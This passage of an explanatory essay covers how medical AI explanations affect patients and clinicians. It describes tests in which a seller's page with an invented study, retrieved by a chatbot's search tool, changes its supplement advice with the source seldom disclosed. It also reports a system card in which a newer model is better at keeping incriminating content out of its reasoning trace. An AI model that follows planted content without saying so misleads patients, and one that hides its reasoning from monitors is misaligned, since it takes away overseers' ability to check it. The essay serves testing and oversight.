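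| Seller's page | Runs that recommend the supplement | Recommendations that mention the claim | Recommendations that identify the seller as its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 20 | – | – |
| Prices and delivery only | 4 of 20 | – | – |
| Invented study | 11 of 20 | 10 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Experts recommend it | 14 of 20 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The control page, which listed only prices, made almost no difference. The expert endorsement added about ten recommendations, but only two of the 14 responses that recommended the supplement mention the endorsement. About four of the other 12 would probably have recommended the supplement anyway. In the remaining roughly eight, the page changed the advice and the reader had no way to know.

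Ten of the 11 responses mention the invented study, but only three reveal that the figure comes from the company selling the product. Counting only mentions therefore makes the results look much better. The tester should decide beforehand whether a numbered link to the seller's page counts as identifying the source. The linked page may fully support the sentence and still be an advertisement, which readers won't discover unless they open it.

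How the page reaches the model may also affect the result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by putting the same information about a user's preferences either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails or browser history. When an answer followed the preference, every model's trace was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the information came from a tool. The questions covered topics such as politics and ethics, so the gap may differ in size for medical advice. Still, a tester who pastes the seller's page into the question could get a higher disclosure rate than the chatbot would have in normal use, and should deliver the page through the search tool instead.

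### When the provider withholds the trace

A reviewer can measure how much a cue changes the recommendation without seeing the chatbot's hidden reasoning trace. This is more urgent to measure than whether the chatbot admits the cue's influence, because a chatbot that ignores the seller's endorsement is safer than one that follows it and says so. If the recommendation changes and the response doesn't mention the cue, the explanation has failed the reader, even if the hidden trace mentions it.

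A summary of the trace is informative only if it mentions the seller's page. If it doesn't, the reviewer can't tell whether the trace never mentioned the page or the model that wrote the summary left the mention out.

Telling the chatbot to disclose its influences may not help. Gema and colleagues told their models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool material and user messages for seven of the 15 models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed preferences in the user's message without recording the decision, so disclosure had not really improved.

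A hospital has more options than a patient. It can ask the provider to run the hospital's cue tests internally and report disclosure rates separately for the trace and the response. OpenAI has released datasets for testing how well a monitor detects problems from its models' traces, and promises to publish results for future frontier reasoning models. These results are worth reading but don't replace a test with medical cues. The hospital could also choose an open-weight model, whose traces it can read and transplant, if that model is accurate enough for the task.

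Access to traces may become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so ordinary medical answers may be less affected.

The hospital can also control what the model reads, so that it relies less on the explanation to disclose what influenced the recommendation. It can keep sellers' pages out of the search results. It can also save every document the system retrieves, so that a reviewer can later remove a suspicious page and run the question again.

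## Presenting the explanation so that patients and clinicians can catch errors

Patients are unlikely to ask a system the same question another 20 times to check its explanation. Even a well-tested system will give some wrong advice, so the explanation should help patients follow good advice and reject bad advice. Following a system's wrong advice is called overreliance.

Researchers can measure overreliance only if they give people some wrong advice, and few do. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 studies that measured whether explanations affected clinicians' trust, and 24 reported a positive effect. Only six studies measured safety. Two of these found that explanations helped, and two found that they did harm.

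People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether they use it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care doctors chose drug and fluid doses for a simulated patient with sepsis, then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation and could change their doses. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. The doctors paid more attention when the recommendation was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations.

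### Skin lesions, lay people and primary care physicians

The largest direct test is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI's prediction was right for ten of the 12. Participants saw the prediction in one of four forms: with only a confidence figure, with a heat map, with similar images, or with a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

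The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed by:

| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They still gave the best average result, because the AI was usually right:

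(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points,

compared with about 4.7 for the prediction alone. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, the written explanations would lower their accuracy by about 4 points and the bare predictions by 3. Someone who looked only at the average would choose the format that did the most damage when the AI was wrong.

The written explanations seldom described features that weren't there. More often they cited ambiguous ones. For example, when the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the explanation mentioned that the mole's two halves did not match. GPT-4V was also explaining a different model's prediction, so its explanations were plausible text from a second component, much like the case that worried Jacovi and Goldberg. A chatbot that explains its own advice might have a different effect, but a lay reader would still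 have only the explanation to judge by.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but people rejected wrong advice about as often with them (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent).

In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases from a photograph. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an account of the published version. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had written explanations.

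Wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, but it could not fall much, because their first answer without AI was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway could accept the AI's wrong answer without becoming less accurate. Xu and colleagues attribute the small drop to the physicians' expertise. Medical students did defer to the AI more on the same task, which suggests that experience helps.

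### Does it matter who answers first?

In each experiment, half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer with the photograph, and later reconsidered with the AI's answer hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

Xu and colleagues also measured the share of participants who gave correct answers only when the AI was right. Seeing the AI first raised this share by about 8 points among lay people, though the increase was not statistically significant. Among physicians with written explanations, it rose by 19 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes the same effect in the published version. However, the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so 19 points is roughly four people. The measure also counts physicians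 as deferential if they reject the AI's wrong diagnosis but give a different wrong one.

Asking for the reader's view first is therefore sensible, but the evidence for it is modest, and some research conflicts with it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions helped doctors more when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis. A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may ignore a good suggestion.

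### Why step-by-step reasons seemed to help radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues' own experiment seems to contradict the skin-lesion results. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
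|---|---|---|---|
| AI's (first) diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed correct advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Step-by-step readers did 7.2 points better than those with the short answer, but they also had better advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and about 15 when it gave a short answer. Since radiologists followed correct advice about 90 per cent of the time, one more correct case could add up to

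0.9 / 20 = 4.5 points

to their average. That could be more than half of the difference. The rest could easily be chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 7.2 points runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The advantage of step-by-step advice remained when they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that the AI got right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0 per cent of the time with step-by-step advice, 89.6 per cent with the short answer and 95.8 per cent with the list. They point out that this second analysis excludes cases where the format made the most difference.

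Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the step-by-step explanation as with the short answer, and much more often with the list of five possibilities. The paper concludes that reasoning helps doctors catch errors, but its results support this only in comparison with the list. Readers may assume that a list covers every possibility and stop thinking of others.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because their designs and readers differed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the prediction was the same whichever explanation came with it, so a better explanation couldn't improve the answer. In the radiology experiment, asking for reasons also changed the answer. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience and were working in their own field, so they could check a stated reason against what they knew. Lay people couldn't, which probably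 explains why a written explanation did them so much more harm when the AI was wrong. But neither study clearly showed that written reasons made professionals better at rejecting wrong advice than a bare or short answer did.

### Citations can mislead experts too

Expertise protects less when the explanation comes with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, many of them about treatment. The physicians answered first, then saw an AI's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could change their own.

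Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. What they did when they and the AI disagreed depended heavily on whether the citations seemed to support the AI:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: ended with the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
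| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row includes only 48 decisions, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so those who already found the AI convincing may have rated its sources more generously. All of these physicians had committed to an answer and been told to judge the sources separately from it, yet in 15 of 23 cases they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one that seemed well supported. The FDA's condition that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation gives them a chance to catch errors, but they may still miss them.

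A wrong suggestion can mislead specialists even when it comes without citations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

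### What gets lost between the chatbot and the patient

All of these experiments gave the AI a complete case, but in ordinary use patients decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant received one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name the conditions they suspected and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

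When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

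Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important facts, and only seven of those users supplied more later. This helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of all conversations. Many users who saw a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7 per cent, so users were barely able to pick out the correct suggestions.

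The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but greater medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix either problem. An explanation can help with the first by listing the facts behind the recommendation and including a request for any important ones that are missing. It can help with the second by stating which suggestion is the main one and what to do about it.

### Experiments on treatment advice

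Treatment is harder to study than diagnosis, which has a right answer that researchers can look up. In an early experiment on treatment, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists scored each possible choice from 0 to 1. The machine-learning recommendations were simulated, and one in three was wrong.

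Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without a recommendation, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with a wrong one. The average was lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced it. When a wrong recommendation came with prescribing rules, which included reasons to avoid a drug, the average was 0.327. The researchers found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation, so this is only a hint that reasons against a drug are more useful than a list of facts behind the recommendation.

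Doctors may also fail to learn from the results of wrong advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians decide whether to give an invented drug to 60 invented patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. In each group, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

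Although the physicians saw each result immediately, they gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 in the first group and 51 in the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. Their own choices made the labels look right, because treating more of the first group meant that more of them would recover (about 65 per cent, against 48 per cent of the second group). In a second experiment the drug did nothing, and the physicians failed to realise it.

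*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, one of two studies from real clinics, reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya where clinicians used a language model during visits in 2024. The model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, it also helped clinicians remove all the risk that reviewers found in the clinicians' first notes, so it probably prevented some harm. The review did not establish how many patients were harmed.

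The other study, *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), covered over 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital and randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Only 17 per cent of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the offer lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share with a test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent.

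Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful, and the experiment can't show which. But a caution that accompanies nearly every mention of antibiotics does little to help patients tell a good prescription from a bad one. Tests also have costs and false alarms, so an explanation should include the drawbacks of whatever it recommends.

Experiments on supplements are harder to find. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a task in which participants talk to a model about two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. They then state a preference and decide whether to give up some of their payment for a trial pack. Researchers could adapt this task to test explanations by making one supplement clearly worse, having the model recommend it to half the participants, and varying the reasons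 the model gives.

### Ask for the reader's view and facts first

The simplest design for clinicians has them enter a provisional decision before they see the AI's answer. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a version in which the AI then suggests other possibilities, which may avoid some of the disadvantages of late advice. The radiologists had trouble with the list of five, which is a reason to keep the suggestions few and to make clear that the list isn't complete.

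A patient often has no medical view to commit to, but he can write down what he wants and what he would accept. Before asking about rapamycin, the man could write that he mainly wants fewer infections and wouldn't accept a higher risk of diabetes, and list the medicines he takes. He can then check whether the answer addresses his aim or a different one, such as fat loss. He can also include these notes in his question, so that the chatbot has facts he might otherwise leave out.

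### Show the size of the effect and what is unknown

Cautious wording is not enough to show uncertainty. In *But it sounded confident*, lay people rated a chatbot as confident whether its wording was confident or tentative. Disclaimers made them only somewhat more willing to seek a second opinion, and the effect depended heavily on the scenario. A confidence figure may not be enough either. The most basic advice in Xu and colleagues' first experiment included one, and lay people's accuracy still fell by 14.6 points when that advice was wrong.

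An explanation should therefore attach the uncertainty to the claim it affects. For rapamycin, "no trial has tested whether it prevents illness in healthy people of 50" shows the man which claim lacks evidence, while "results may vary" could follow any sentence about the drug. The explanation should also give benefits and harms as absolute numbers over the same period, because research on risk communication has long found that a relative reduction persuades both patients and doctors more easily than the same benefit in absolute terms. None of the AI experiments above tested whether absolute numbers help people reject wrong advice, so their value for that purpose is an inference.

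Xu suggests in the Columbia article that a health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. This warning would be useful if the system kept it for answers that are less reliable than usual, because readers would soon learn to skip a warning that appeared every time.

### Name the fact that would overturn the advice

Supporting reasons are easy to find even for wrong advice, as the mole and citation examples show. Readers can catch an error more easily if they know what would make the advice wrong and can check it. For the woman taking metformin, the explanation could read: "Continue at this dose if your eGFR is 45 or higher. Yours was 85. If a newer test is below 45, ask your doctor about a lower dose before you continue." She can check this against her latest result without knowing how metformin works.

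An explanation should name any fact that counts against the recommendation, mainly because this gives the reader something specific to look up. The closest evidence comes from the antidepressant experiment, in which accuracy fell less with rules that included reasons to avoid a drug, but that difference could be chance. The fact should appear next to the recommendation, because a reader who is already persuaded may not reach the end of a long answer.

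For the man of 50, an explanation built this way might read:

> I don't recommend weekly rapamycin for you now. No trial has shown that it keeps healthy people of your age well or helps them live longer. In a 13-week trial in older people, the rapamycin group had 99 adverse events and the placebo group had 63. Your slow response to vaccination doesn't change my advice, because a related drug did not reduce respiratory illness in its largest trial. A long trial showing fewer illnesses in people like you would change my advice. If you are already taking rapamycin, I need to know which other medicines you use, because some antibiotics and antifungal drugs can raise the amount of rapamycin in your blood to dangerous levels.

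This is shorter than many chatbot answers and leaves out mTOR, which wouldn't help him decide.

### Test the format with wrong advice

A hospital or developer can test whether its format works by randomly assigning readers to see the same set of advice, some of it wrong, in different formats. Only the format must differ between groups, or the test will repeat the problem in the radiology experiment. The results should show separately how often readers accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

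Measuring the second figure takes many participants because only decisions on wrong advice count towards it. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 60 to 40 per cent, a tester needs about 100 such decisions for each format. If one answer in ten is wrong, the tester needs about 1,000 decisions per format in total. Raising the share of wrong answers would save time, but participants might notice and become more suspicious than real patients.

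Language models can't replace human readers in tests. When Bean and colleagues used simulated participants instead of people, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. The testers should include people like those who will use the system, which for a public chatbot means people with no medical training.
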